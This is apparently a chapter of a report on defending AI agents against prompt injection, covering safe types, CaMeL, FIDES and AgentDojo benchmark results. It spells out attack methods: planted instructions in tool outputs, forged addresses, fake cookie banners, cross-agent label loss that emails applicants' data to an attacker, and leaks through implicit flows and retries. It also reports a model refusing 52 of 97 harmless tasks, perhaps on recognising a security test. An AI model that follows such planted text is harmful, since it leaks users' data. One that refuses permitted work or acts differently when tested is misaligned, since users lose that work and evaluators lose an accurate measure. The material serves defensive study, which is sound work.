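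Google did the same for SQL. *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety* explains that Google's interface to its Spanner database accepts a query only as a `TrustedSqlString`. Developers can build one from literal text and trusted configuration files, but the builder has no function for adding an arbitrary string, so a visitor's input can enter the query only as a parameter. Unlike the `execute` function in the help-desk example, this interface gives developers no easy way to write an unsafe query.

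### What happened to the bugs and the workload

Wang and colleagues report on one of Google's most actively developed web applications, which had a few tens of developers working on its browser code. People found 10 DOM-based XSS flaws in it in the year before the developers adopted the new rules, 2 during the year of the changeover, and 1 in the year after.

Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, even with numbers this small. If the true rate had stayed the same, 11 flaws would split as unevenly as 10 and 1 only about 1% of the time. Selection is a bigger concern, since this team was one of the first to adopt the rules and may have been unusually careful in other ways. Researchers outside the company may also have spent less time on the product.

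The company-wide figures help with both concerns. After mandatory checks began in early 2018, DOM-based XSS made up a shrinking share of serious flaws reported by outsiders. Over the same period, a growing share of the remaining cases came from old code that didn't use the safe interfaces, even though the amount of such code was falling. An unrelated measure would not obviously have improved new code so much more than old code. Wang and colleagues had only observational data, and they say a controlled experiment would be extremely difficult at this scale.

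*Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety* covers a longer period. Around 2014, Google tended to find tens of XSS flaws a year in each large application such as Gmail. A decade later, the yearly number was in the low single digits across all applications built on its safe frameworks. Google Photos had never had one reported, and SQL injection had almost disappeared from Google's own code. These are round numbers from the people who built the system. XSS also fell from 30% of Google's payments to outside bug finders in 2018 to 4.1% in 2023. Report URI's *Client-Side Security Reporting* attributes this drop to the adoption of CSP, but Google was introducing safe types during the same years, so the payment figures don't show how much each contributed.

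The developers seem to have adapted easily. After an initial campaign, they posted about one question a week on Google's internal forum, while submitting around 10,000 changes a week that involved JavaScript. In the first five months of large-scale adoption, security experts averaged fewer than eight requests for exceptions a week. When the compiler rejected a line, it usually suggested a replacement, as did the warnings that Gorski and colleagues added to a cryptography library.

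Google had advantages that few organizations share. Nearly all its code is in one repository, everyone uses the same build system, and nobody can submit code without a review. A small security team could therefore change the rules for tens of thousands of engineers at once. Wang and colleagues list these conditions and say that the fewer of them an organization meets, the more work adoption will take. A determined developer can still get around the types with an unusual type conversion, so Google relies on reviewers to notice such code.

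### Putting the check in the browser

Other organizations can't easily impose Google's compiler on all their developers, so Google proposed Trusted Types, a version for browsers. When a site turns it on through a CSP header, the browser raises an error if a script passes a plain string to a dangerous operation. These operations accept only values produced by functions the site has registered as policies. The browser checks this while the page runs, so the check also covers libraries the site's developers didn't write.

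In *Adopting Trusted Types in Production Web Frameworks to Prevent DOM-Based Cross-Site Scripting* (2021), Wang, Guðmundsson and Kotowicz report how much work it took to make Angular, a large web framework, compatible with Trusted Types. Four security engineers and an intern worked on it part-time for about six months. They spent about six weeks on design and implementation, and most of the rest on learning how Angular worked and talking with its maintainers. They produced 14 sets of changes, with about 2,600 lines of new or modified code, and also found and fixed a previously unknown vulnerability. Smaller frameworks took days or weeks.

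That takes little effort per application when a framework does it, because every application that uses the framework benefits. But Trusted Types doesn't check whether a policy does anything useful. A site can register a default policy that converts every string into a trusted value without changing it, which removes both the errors and the protection. Angular's developers could have done this in minutes, but they put the conversions whose safety Angular can't guarantee into separate policies with "unsafe" in their names. A site has to allow those policies explicitly, so a reviewer can find them.

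All major browsers have supported Trusted Types since February 2026, when Firefox joined Chrome, Edge and Safari, according to URIports' *Beyond script-src*. Four months later, Report URI found the setting that enforces it in only 318 of 170,057 policies, or 0.2%. In the Almanac's crawl, however, one identical Trusted Types header made up about 12% of the policies on mobile pages. Its reporting address refers to an Android service, and the Almanac has no explanation for it, so it probably doesn't reflect decisions by many separate sites.

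Google and the wider web had much the same safe types available, but Google's compiler required them in new code. A site on the open web has to turn them on and then fix whatever breaks, and developers can forget to use safe types when they are optional.

### A database parser and a language model

The same design could work for prompts. A library for calling models could define an instruction type, built only from literal text in the program, and a request type, built only from the logged-in user's input. Everything else would go in a separate field, which the library would always mark as untrusted. Python has had a type for literal strings since version 3.11, but only optional checking tools enforce it. If the help-desk developer tried to paste tickets into the system prompt, the type check would fail.

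Any text from a database would count as untrusted until a reviewed exception covered it, so nobody would need to work out who can write to a table. But notes from colleagues would get the same label as tickets from strangers. In web pages this does little harm, since an escaped note looks the same to the reader as an unescaped one. A language model that acts on the label, however, might ignore a colleague's legitimate instructions, as Motwani's agents prompted users again for details the agents already had.

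The more serious difference is what happens after the text has been marked correctly. CISA and the FBI write that parameterized queries ensure "the system treats user input as data". This is true of a database because its parser fixes the command's structure before it handles the value. The guarantee covers every possible value, and repeated attempts don't weaken it.

A language model has no such step, and training has only made it less likely to follow instructions in the ticket. A parameterized query makes *a1*, the attack success rate on marked inputs, zero, so an application that uses one everywhere has no SQL injection left. With a model, marking all untrusted text correctly lowers the average rate only to *a1*. A new model could also have a different *a1*, and the developer would have to test again to find out.

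Web pages fall between the two cases. A browser follows fixed rules, so correctly escaped text always stays text, but the rules are complicated enough that developers often choose the wrong escaping. Google was able to remove that choice with better tools only because correct escaping works every time.

SQL also never needs a value, such as a customer's name, to change what a command does, so the database can rule that out completely. But the help-desk assistant is supposed to act on honest requests in tickets, so a strict rule that nothing in a ticket may affect its actions would prevent much of its work as well as the attack.

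Safe types could therefore ensure that callers mark untrusted text, but they would not make the model follow the marks. An exact boundary would require ordinary code outside the model to use the marks to determine which actions are allowed, as the database parser determines which text belongs to the command.

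## CaMeL, an interpreter that tracks where each value came from

In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues from Google DeepMind put such code around the model. Their system, CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning"), turns the user's request into a short program and runs it in an interpreter that records where every value came from. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks that record against a policy. The planning model never reads the data, so it doesn't have to tell instructions from data. But somebody still has to specify how far to trust each tool's output and which calls to allow.

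### A planner that never reads the data

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed the design that CaMeL extends. A privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools, so an instruction planted in that text can't trigger an action directly. An ordinary software controller passes values between the two models.

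Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model sends the controller a command to fetch it, and the controller stores the text as `$VAR1` and returns only that name. The privileged model then requests a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller pastes the email into a prompt for the quarantined model, stores the answer as `$VAR2`, and again returns only the name. The privileged model then sends a command to show `$VAR2` to the user. Neither the email nor the summary enters the context of the privileged model, which is the one with access to tools. Willison allowed the privileged model to see the quarantined model's answer only when the controller can check it against a fixed list of categories.

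This stops an attacker from adding actions, but the attacker can still change the values that planned actions use. Debenedetti and colleagues give the example of a user who wants to send Bob the document he requested and says that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to find the address in the notes, and anyone who can write in them may get it to return a different one. The assistant then follows its plan but sends the document to the wrong person. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) acknowledged this flaw in the original pattern.

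In CaMeL, the privileged model writes its whole plan in advance as a program in a restricted form of Python, using only the user's request. The interpreter runs the program and calls the quarantined model wherever the program needs information from untrusted text. Every value carries labels, called capabilities, that record its sources and who may read it. A value computed from others inherits all their sources but only the readers they have in common.

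The policies are Python functions. According to *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), a policy receives the tool call, its arguments and their capabilities, and returns either permission or a refusal with a reason.

### Sending Bob his file

A simplified program for the request about Bob might look like this:

```python
notes   = read_notes("last meeting")
name    = ask_quarantined("Which file does Bob want?", notes, str)
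address = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's address?", notes, Email)
file    = get_file(name)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=file)
```

Suppose Bob and an outside contractor can both edit the notes, and the user has shared the file with Bob but not with the contractor. The variables then have these capabilities:

| Variable | Sources | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| `notes` | The notes tool, with text by the user, Bob and the contractor | The same three people |
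| `name` | Everything behind `notes`, and the quarantined model | The same three people |
| `address` | Everything behind `notes`, and the quarantined model | The same three people |
| `file` | The file tool, and everything behind `name` | The user and Bob |

Suppose also that the policy lets the program read notes and files freely. It lets the program send an email if the user supplied the recipient's address directly, or if the recipient already has permission to read everything in the message.

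If the notes give Bob's real address, line 3 returns it. The address is untrusted because the contractor could have written it, but Bob is a permitted reader of the file, so CaMeL sends the email without prompting the user.

Now the contractor adds a new address for Bob to the notes. Line 3 returns it, and line 5 tries to send the file there. The new address doesn't belong to a permitted reader, so the policy blocks the call, and the application can stop or ask the user. If the contractor instead writes an instruction to forward the whole inbox, it has no effect, because no line in the program forwards the inbox.

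The contractor can still influence line 4 by writing that Bob wants the salary spreadsheet. If Bob may read that spreadsheet, the policy allows the call and Bob gets the wrong file, which does little harm. Willison's summary of CaMeL uses a looser rule that checks only whether the recipient is trusted. If the user had typed Bob's address into the request, this rule would let the contractor make the assistant send Bob any file the user can open. The stricter policy limits the

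contractor to files Bob may read because somebody wrote that extra condition into the policy function by hand.

### Results on AgentDojo

Nearly all tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and other colleagues published in 2024. It simulates an office workspace, a Slack server, a bank account and a travel service. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) counts 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attacker goals in the benchmark. AgentDojo pairs each task with every attacker goal in the same setting and plants the attack in a tool's output, which makes 949 attack cases in the current version and 629 in the original. It then checks whether the agent did the user's task and whether it did what the attacker wanted.

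The first version of the CaMeL paper reported that CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks. The revised version reports 77%, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

How much CaMeL reduces task completion varies a lot by model. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, cite CaMeL's published results, in which GPT-4o completed 53.6% of tasks without an attack and 54.5% under attack, and no attacks succeeded. They ran GPT-4o themselves without a defense, and it completed 83.0% of tasks without an attack and 50.0% under attack, with 57.7% of attacks succeeding. GPT-4o therefore completed about a third fewer tasks with CaMeL when there was no attack, and slightly more under attack.

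Debenedetti and colleagues report that CaMeL needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an ordinary agent. *AgentSys* (2026) reports that, when run with GPT-4o-mini, CaMeL used 6.09 million tokens in total, while Progent and DRIFT, two other systems that control tool calls, used 2.60 and 2.37 million.

Other teams have mostly completed fewer tasks with CaMeL than its designers did. When Nikolaou and colleagues ran it with Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks, it completed 49 of the 97 tasks. In *SecureClaw* (2026), an adapted version completed 29 of 97 and stopped all 629 attacks.

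Some of this security comes from agents that do very little. *MetaPermit* (2026) ran CaMeL with the model MiniMax-M2.7 and examined 5,581 attacked runs in which both the attack and the user's task failed. In 4,706 of them, the agent made at most two tool calls and then stopped with a message. CaMeL needs a model that reliably writes a complete, valid program, and this one often didn't. Dongol (2026) notes in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* that a monitor that denies every call is trivially secure, so testers have to measure completed tasks separately.

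A 0% attack success rate on AgentDojo is also weaker evidence than it looks. Bhagwatkar and colleagues achieved it, while completing 74.1% of tasks, by having a model rewrite tool results to remove suspicious text. They concluded that the benchmark's attacks are too weak and that some of its success checks are faulty. The better argument for CaMeL is its design, in which the planner doesn't read an attacker's instructions, however cleverly they are worded.

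### The price of the policies

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) separated the effect of CaMeL's two-model structure from that of its policies. They ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each, with the policies on and off. The table counts only the attacked runs that finished.

| Model | Policies | Ordinary runs completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
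| GPT-5.2 | Off | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2 | On | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | Off | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | On | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |

The policies stopped the last few attacks but reduced the number of completed tasks by almost half. Most of the protection came from the structure. In 97 of the 144 task-attack pairs, the attacker needed a tool call or file read that a program for the user's task would never contain.

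The table probably understates how much policies help. Most of AgentDojo's attacks are instructions to the agent, which is the wrong approach against CaMeL. An attacker who knew CaMeL's design would instead plant a plausible false address, and only a policy can stop that.

Two of the attacks that succeeded with the policies off show how a plan can remove the protection it is meant to provide. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planner didn't have the file's contents, so it wrote a loop that looked up each instruction and ran the matching tool, which let whoever wrote the file call the tools.

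TypeGuard, a system with policies similar to CaMeL's, also completes fewer tasks when its policies are on. Garby and colleagues cite a comparison on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks in which TypeGuard completed 15 with its policies off and 8 with them on, while CaMeL completed 7. Many of these tasks, like the help desk's, require the agent to act on a stranger's text. Garby and colleagues' own agent can declare in its program, before it reads anything, that it will accept certain untrusted data. With GPT-5.2, it completed 36 of 48 runs on the banking tasks. Two of its 432 attacked runs with that model failed. In both, a user had told the agent to make whatever payment a text file specified, and the attacker had replaced the file.

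### Places where the tracking stops

Garby and colleagues also found ways for secrets to leak out of CaMeL's interpreter. CaMeL blocks a program that sends a stranger an email only when an account balance is high, because the condition depends on secret data. A longer program gets around this:

```python
low, rich = True, True
if balance > limit: low = False
if low: rich = False
if rich: send_email(stranger, "rich")
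```

If the balance is above the limit, line 2 sets `low` to false and labels it secret. The condition in line 3 is then false, so its assignment never runs, `rich` keeps its public label, and line 4 passes the check. The stranger gets an email only when the balance is high, so the email reveals the secret. An interpreter that labels only the assignments it runs can't catch this. The attacker doesn't write the program, though, so the leak happens only if the planner writes one like this for some other reason.

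A second leak comes from retries. If a program fails, CaMeL has the planner write another, and this retry loop runs outside the tracked interpreter. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit about a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal the rest. CaMeL censors error messages to limit this, but without a formal guarantee. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) describes another leak, from loops whose length depends on a secret. If a program fetches a web page n times, where n is secret, the site's access log will reveal n.

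Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter treated an untrusted value as trusted when a program inserted it into a string literal. This is their most relevant finding for marking, because joining strings removed the label, as it does when the help-desk code pastes tickets into a prompt.

Labels can also get lost between agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a main agent gave work to two others, all three protected by CaMeL. A user asked the system to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address. The main agent inserted the summary into a sentence telling the notification agent what to send. That agent's planner treated the whole sentence, including the planted instruction, as its user's request and added a line that emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

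The fix resembles a parameterized query. An agent passes its instruction in one argument and any data in another, and the interpreter rejects an instruction that depends on a tool's output. The table shows how often attacks succeeded when Peters-Gill and colleagues split AgentDojo's tools among several agents. They ran CaMeL without policies.

| Model | Ordinary tasks completed without CaMeL | Successful attacks without CaMeL | With CaMeL on each agent |
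|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

All the attacks that still worked against CaMeL crossed from one agent to another in this way, and the separate data argument stopped them. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without a defense, so AgentDojo can no longer show whether CaMeL makes that model safer. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had a low attack success rate, probably because it could do so little of anything. Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks on the original benchmark or its multi-agent version, perhaps because it recognized a security test.

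Models that plan better also lose less performance under CaMeL's restrictions. On a separate set of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across the five models, but by 13.4 points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The separate data argument lowered the rate by another 3.2 points on average.

### Agents that click instead of calling tools

Some agents operate a computer by clicking at coordinates on its screen. This is hard for CaMeL, whose planner must finish the program before any model has looked at the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write branches for every situation it could foresee, such as a cookie banner or an unexpected login page. A quarantined model looks at each screenshot, and its answers determine which branch the program takes. The average program had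 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 tool calls and 4 branches on AgentDojo.

Foerster and colleagues report that large commercial models kept up to 57% of their performance under CaMeL, counting a task as solved if any of five programs solved it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do 109 of the automatically graded tasks unprotected. Under CaMeL, it solved 62 of those within five attempts, but only 31 on the first. CaMeL used 1.88 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent. A version based on Microsoft's FIDES, which calls the planner again at every step, used 29.6 times as many.

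The researchers ran this system without policies, because writing a policy requires knowing what an action does. A rule can restrict who receives an email, but a click might log in or delete data depending on what is under the pointer. An attacker can therefore steer the program into a harmful branch it already contains. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The program routinely looked for cookie notices, so the agent clicked the fake one and arrived on the attacker's site. Comparing the screenshot with the page's code caught the trick in one kind of banner advertisement but missed it in another.

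The help desk has a similar problem when a staff member asks the assistant to deal with the open tickets, because the planner doesn't know what the senders want. It could write a branch for each of several fixed categories, such as invoice requests and complaints, and have the quarantined model sort each ticket into one. A stranger could then word a ticket to select a particular branch, and a policy on outgoing email would have to prevent invoices from going to the wrong person.

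CaMeL's structure is hard to adapt to some kinds of agent. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted it to agents that work in a command shell and tested five models on 200 attack cases each. The adaptation didn't lower the attack rate by more than chance could explain. The paper limits this conclusion to its own version.

### What people still write by hand

Debenedetti and colleagues say prompt injection is not yet solved. In a passage Willison quotes, they write that CaMeL suffers from "users needing to codify and specify security policies and maintain them."

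Nikolaou and colleagues' attempt to reproduce CaMeL's rules gives an idea of how much work this takes. For AgentDojo's 74 tools, CaMeL has 28 policies for tools that change something and code to label the output of 46 functions that only return data, so roughly every tool needed its own security decision. Nobody seems to have published how many hours this took. A company would also have to revisit the rules whenever it added or changed a tool, whereas a benchmark's tools don't change.

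A policy can be short. The one for changing a bank password allows the call only if the new password came from a trusted source. Labels are often harder to write. Either the user or a stranger may have written a calendar event's description, and the list of people who may read the event depends on the invitations. In the workspace setting, Nikolaou and colleagues could only partly determine the trust labels of 13 of the 14 labeled functions before the program ran, because those labels also depended on facts such as who had written a particular item. The same is true of a tool that searches support tickets.

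Tool descriptions also need more work. An ordinary agent can call a tool and then look at its output, but CaMeL's planner has to write code that handles the output without seeing it. Peters-Gill and colleagues therefore added the exact output format to every tool description, as CaMeL's designers had done. They consider this a modest, one-time job.

Tallam and Miller, who work at the security company SentinelAI, expect a company with hundreds of tools to end up with duplicated and inconsistent policies that nobody audits centrally. They recommend a dedicated policy language with reusable rules, such as a rule that allows sharing only within the company. They give no measurements of the problem.

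Someone will eventually add a tool and forget to label its output. Two systems related to CaMeL handle missing information in opposite ways. Nikolaou and colleagues' checker, which examines programs before they run, treats a value as tainted when it can't tell whether the value is trustworthy. Garby and colleagues' language for agents treats an unlabeled value as trusted and public, so a forgotten label there fails open. Tallam and Miller describe CaMeL as rejecting any call with untrusted arguments by default, so a missing policy would block legitimate work. A missing label could still let an attacker's value through if the interpreter took it for trusted.

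Even then, a missing label does less harm in CaMeL than in a chat API. The planner reads no tool output, labeled or unlabeled, so forgetting to label the ticket tool can't let a stranger's ticket add a tool call. It only removes the check on the values that the ticket supplies. CaMeL protects the choice of actions from every tool result without any marking, so *m* in the coverage formula matters only for the arguments.

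The caller still has to keep untrusted text separate from the user's request, because CaMeL trusts the request completely and no interpreter can take over this job. If the help-desk code fetches the tickets first and pastes them into the request, the planner treats them as the staff member's words and writes a program that may follow instructions in them. The same problem arises when a user pastes in a stranger's email, as Willison warned when proposing the two-model pattern.

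### Confirmations that people approve by habit

When a policy refuses a call, the application can ask the user to approve it. This lets some blocked tasks go ahead, but the user may not read the question before answering. Willison predicted in 2023 that users would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible. Debenedetti and colleagues also describe user fatigue as an unsolved problem.

Nikolaou and colleagues' run gives a rough estimate of how often users would be asked for approval. With no attack present, the policies blocked 17 of the 97 tasks in both their system and CaMeL. CaMeL alone failed to complete another 9, mostly because of its policies. If every block became a request for approval, users would see one in about 18% to 27% of harmless tasks. If one task in a thousand contained an attack (an invented figure), a user would approve about 180 to 270 legitimate requests for every malicious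 one they saw, and would have little reason to expect the next one to be malicious.

These runs had no human users, so they can't show how often people would approve a malicious call. Motwani's simulated careless user approved some, but how often it did so depends on how careless its designer made it.

Tallam and Miller propose asking the user for confirmation less often. The agent could read public or internally open data after a basic check. Changes within the user's own files would need a quick confirmation if they used untrusted data, and irreversible or outward-facing actions, such as payments, would need stronger approval. Someone would have to sort every tool into these groups, in addition to writing the rules already written by hand.

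The exact scope of the user's approval also matters. Dongol proved this with a small model of an agent that reads an email, gets the user's approval for a reply and then sends it. If the approval covers the next use of the email tool, a planted instruction can make the agent use that approval to send private data to the attacker, and the monitor then blocks the reply the user wanted to send. If the approval covers only the exact message, the attacker learns nothing from the messages that arrive, though an attacker who can also time them may learn whether the private data happened to equal the approved reply. A help-desk confirmation should therefore show the recipient's address and the invoices, and the staff member who approves it has to compare that address with the customer's.

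## FIDES and trackers that infer labels

CaMeL's planner has to write its program before it sees any data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) presents a more flexible system, FIDES, which keeps the usual agent loop, in which the model picks one tool call, gets the result and picks the next. FIDES labels everything that passes through the loop and checks the labels before each call.

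### Two labels and a rule for combining them

Labels can hold any metadata, but most systems use them for integrity and confidentiality, according to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026). The integrity label is trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and the confidentiality label is public (L, for low) or secret (H, for high). The labels are ordered by how much they restrict what the agent may do with the data, so T comes before U and L before H.

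A set of labels with such an order is a lattice if any two labels have a join, written ⊔. (A full lattice also needs the opposite operation, which FIDES doesn't use.) The join is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. For example:

*(T, H) ⊔ (U, L) = (U, H)*

A summary of a secret internal memo and a public web page is therefore both untrusted and secret.

Finer labels can list the people who may read the data and those who may have written it. The join then keeps only the readers that two lists have in common, as in CaMeL, and combines the lists of possible writers. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example where this prevents a leak even though nobody attacked the agent. Alex's inbox holds sales figures from Priya and a question about them from Marco. A reply based on both emails may be read by {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco}, which is only Alex,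 so the agent can't send it to Marco without asking.

FIDES can't determine which parts of the input influenced a model's output, so it gives the output the join of all the input's labels. Two rules cover most tools: a call with serious consequences must be labeled trusted, and data may go only to people listed as readers in its label.

### One stranger's email

Suppose a user asks the agent to read the latest three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. Two of the emails come from colleagues and are labeled trusted, and the third comes from a stranger.

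In an ordinary agent loop with labels, the context starts as trusted because it holds only the developer's instructions and the user's request. The three emails then arrive, and the join of T, T and U is U. Everything the model produces from then on is untrusted, so the policy blocks the call to create the meeting a colleague asked for, even if the stranger's email was only a newsletter. No later message can make the context trusted again, so the agent can't take any consequential action for the rest of the run.

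FIDES avoids this by storing a result in a variable when the result's label is more restrictive than the context's. The planner gets only the variable's name, but it can pass the variable to another tool or ask a quarantined model about it, as in CaMeL. The table adapts Costa and colleagues' five-step plan to this inbox.

| Step | Tool call | What the planner sees afterward | Label of the context |
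|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read three emails | The colleagues' emails and a name for the stranger's | Trusted |
| 2 | Ask the quarantined model whether the stranger wants a meeting, yes or no | A name for the answer | Trusted |
| 3 | Inspect the answer | "Yes" | Untrusted, but only a yes or no |
| 4 | Ask the quarantined model for the date, time and participants | A name for the details | As in step 3 |
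| 5 | Create the event from the details | A confirmation | As in step 3 |

Step 3 works because the label also records the type of data. Types are ordered by how much information they can carry: a yes or no, a choice from a fixed list, then free text. A policy can allow calendar events when the context contains an untrusted yes or no, but refuse them when it contains untrusted free text. The stranger can cause a meeting to appear with any title, which is roughly what the user asked for, but can't use a yes or no to give the planner new instructions.

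Letting untrusted data count as trusted in this way is called endorsement, and releasing secret data to a wider audience is called declassification. Both are deliberate exceptions to the join rule, and somebody has to decide where they are safe. An untrusted yes or no is harmless when the question is about a calendar, but could be enough for theft when the question is whether to pay an invoice. The type label also doesn't record how many answers the context holds. Joining one yes-or-no label with another gives the same label, so after ten such answers the context may hold ten untrusted bits and still have the label it had after one. An attacker would find this hard to exploit, because the planner chooses the questions.

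A common safeguard, robust declassification, lets an agent share data with more people only if nothing untrusted could have influenced that decision. Microsoft's sample policy for its Teams chat service allows a message if the context is trusted or if everyone in the channel is already allowed to read the contents. Otherwise, the policy requires the agent to ask the user.

### What FIDES guarantees, and what it costs

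FIDES can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. If any two starting states of the stored data have the same public data, running the same sequence of tool calls on both must leave their public data identical. The agent therefore can't copy a secret into a public place.

The agent can still reveal a secret through its choice of calls, for instance by sending an email only when an account balance is high. To prevent that, FIDES would have to forbid almost every public action after the agent had read anything secret, which Costa and colleagues considered too restrictive. FIDES also doesn't guarantee correct answers. A hostile email can make the quarantined model return an empty summary, and the agent will send it.

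The table shows Costa and colleagues' results on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The injection counts leave out cases that the researchers judged the benchmark had scored wrongly.

| Agent | Policies | Successful injections | Workspace tasks completed | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Off | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, with labels | On | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
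| FIDES | Off | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES | On | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Adding labels and policies to an ordinary agent cut its task completion rate from 84% to 42%, averaged over the four settings. FIDES raised the rate to 50%. GPT-4o often confused variable names or failed to use the quarantined model. OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, handled variables much better, and with o1 and no policies, FIDES came within 6.3 percentage points of the ordinary agent. Newer models would probably narrow the gap further.

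Some of the loss is intended. In more than 40% of the banking and Slack tasks, the right steps depend on what the tools return, and several tasks tell the agent to follow instructions in a file. Costa and colleagues left typed answers out of this experiment because few of the tasks needed them, so the results don't show how well step 3 of the email plan works.

The experiment doesn't test marking either. The researchers labeled a field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it, so *m*, the share of untrusted inputs marked, had to be 100% for those attacks. A real developer doesn't know which fields future attacks will use. In one task, the user wanted a new password if a transaction looked suspicious. The planner saw only amounts and dates, which were labeled trusted, decided that a large amount was suspicious, and changed the password. But someone who sends the user money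 chooses the amount as well as the subject line, so an attacker could set either one.

### A feature that developers have to turn on

In May 2026 Microsoft added FIDES to the Python version of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents, according to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026). Microsoft marked it as experimental, and it does nothing until the developer adds a configuration object to the agent. Enforcement and hiding are then both on by default.

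The developer still has to label what each tool returns. In Microsoft's example, a tool fetches a GitHub issue and marks the text as untrusted because anyone can open an issue. If the developer forgets, the framework applies a default label. Microsoft's launch post gives that default as trusted and public, but the framework's documentation gives it as untrusted and public, "so a tool you forgot to annotate fails closed rather than open." Microsoft may have changed the default after launch, since the post asked developers whether a stricter one would be worth the trouble.

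Two other rules in the documentation could undo the stricter default. Unlabeled content counts as trusted, and the output of a tool with no declared label gets the combined label of its inputs. Suppose the help-desk developer writes an unlabeled tool that searches tickets, and a staff member types a customer's name. The name is trusted, so the tickets would be trusted too under the second rule. A developer can't tell from the documentation which rule takes precedence and would have to test it.

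On confidentiality, all the descriptions agree that unlabeled data is treated as public. A rule against sending private data to a public channel would therefore not block customers' invoices returned by an unlabeled tool. Tools that take actions also need their own declarations. In Microsoft's walkthrough, a tool without one still runs in an untrusted context, so an unannotated email tool might too. However, a setting that lists the tools allowed in such contexts suggests a stricter rule.

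GitHub Copilot's command-line agent has an experimental version of the same controls behind a feature flag. It covers selected tools from GitHub's own MCP server and doesn't yet support other servers.

### Why a team might turn it off again

Microsoft hasn't published how much legitimate work the untrusted default blocks. The closest measurement comes from Costa and colleagues, whose ordinary agent completed half as many tasks with labels as without them. Marking every unlabeled source as untrusted would restrict that agent further, because the researchers had marked only the fields that attacks used. Hiding tool results in variables would recover some of the loss but would require extra model calls.

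This problem is called over-tainting, or label creep. *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains that any item in an agent's history could in theory influence its next call, so a cautious tracker lets one tainted item restrict everything after it. If each tool result had an independent 20% chance of being untrusted (an invented figure), the context would still be trusted only 33% of the time after five results and 11% after ten. Even a result the task doesn't need can taint the context. In one of Costa and colleagues' Slack tasks, the planner listed all the channels although the user had already named the right one, and the list lowered the context's integrity.

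At the help desk, with hiding off, a single ticket would block every later email or send it for approval, including emails a staff member had dictated. The developer can end this by changing one setting, either to trust unlabeled tools by default or to turn off enforcement while leaving the labels in place. Microsoft recommends a dry run with enforcement off, so that a team can check the audit log for what would have been blocked and turn enforcement on "once the false-positive rate is acceptable." If a team never finds the rate acceptable, enforcement stays off and the labels block nothing, like Ruby's at its default level.

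Nobody seems to have counted how many teams do this. But developers disabled certificate checks for a similar reason, and FIDES blocks correct programs more often than certificate checks do.

### Estimating where the taint went

Several research systems try to reduce over-tainting by working out which inputs influenced an output. Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and others that looks for a subset of the model's inputs that would produce a similar answer. The method then regenerates the answer from that subset alone and gives the new answer only the subset's labels. If the stranger's newsletter made no difference to the meeting request, the method leaves it out and the answer can stay trusted. Zhong and colleagues, who propose a rival method, estimate that the search takes 16 to 64 extra model calls for a lattice with four to six levels.

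Before the model acts, RTBAS, Zhong and colleagues' own system, uses a screener to predict which parts of the history the next step needs. RTBAS joins the labels of those parts, then hides every part of the history whose label is more restrictive than the joined label. If a staff member reads some tickets and then asks the model to email a colleague about something unrelated, the screener should leave out the tickets, so the email can go without a confirmation.

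Because the rest is hidden from the model, a bad prediction can't produce a false trusted label, as long as the original labels were right. If the screener includes too much, the user gets an unnecessary confirmation request. If it leaves out something the model needs, the model may fail at the task. A summary gets the label of whatever the model was allowed to read, so paraphrase doesn't need separate treatment.

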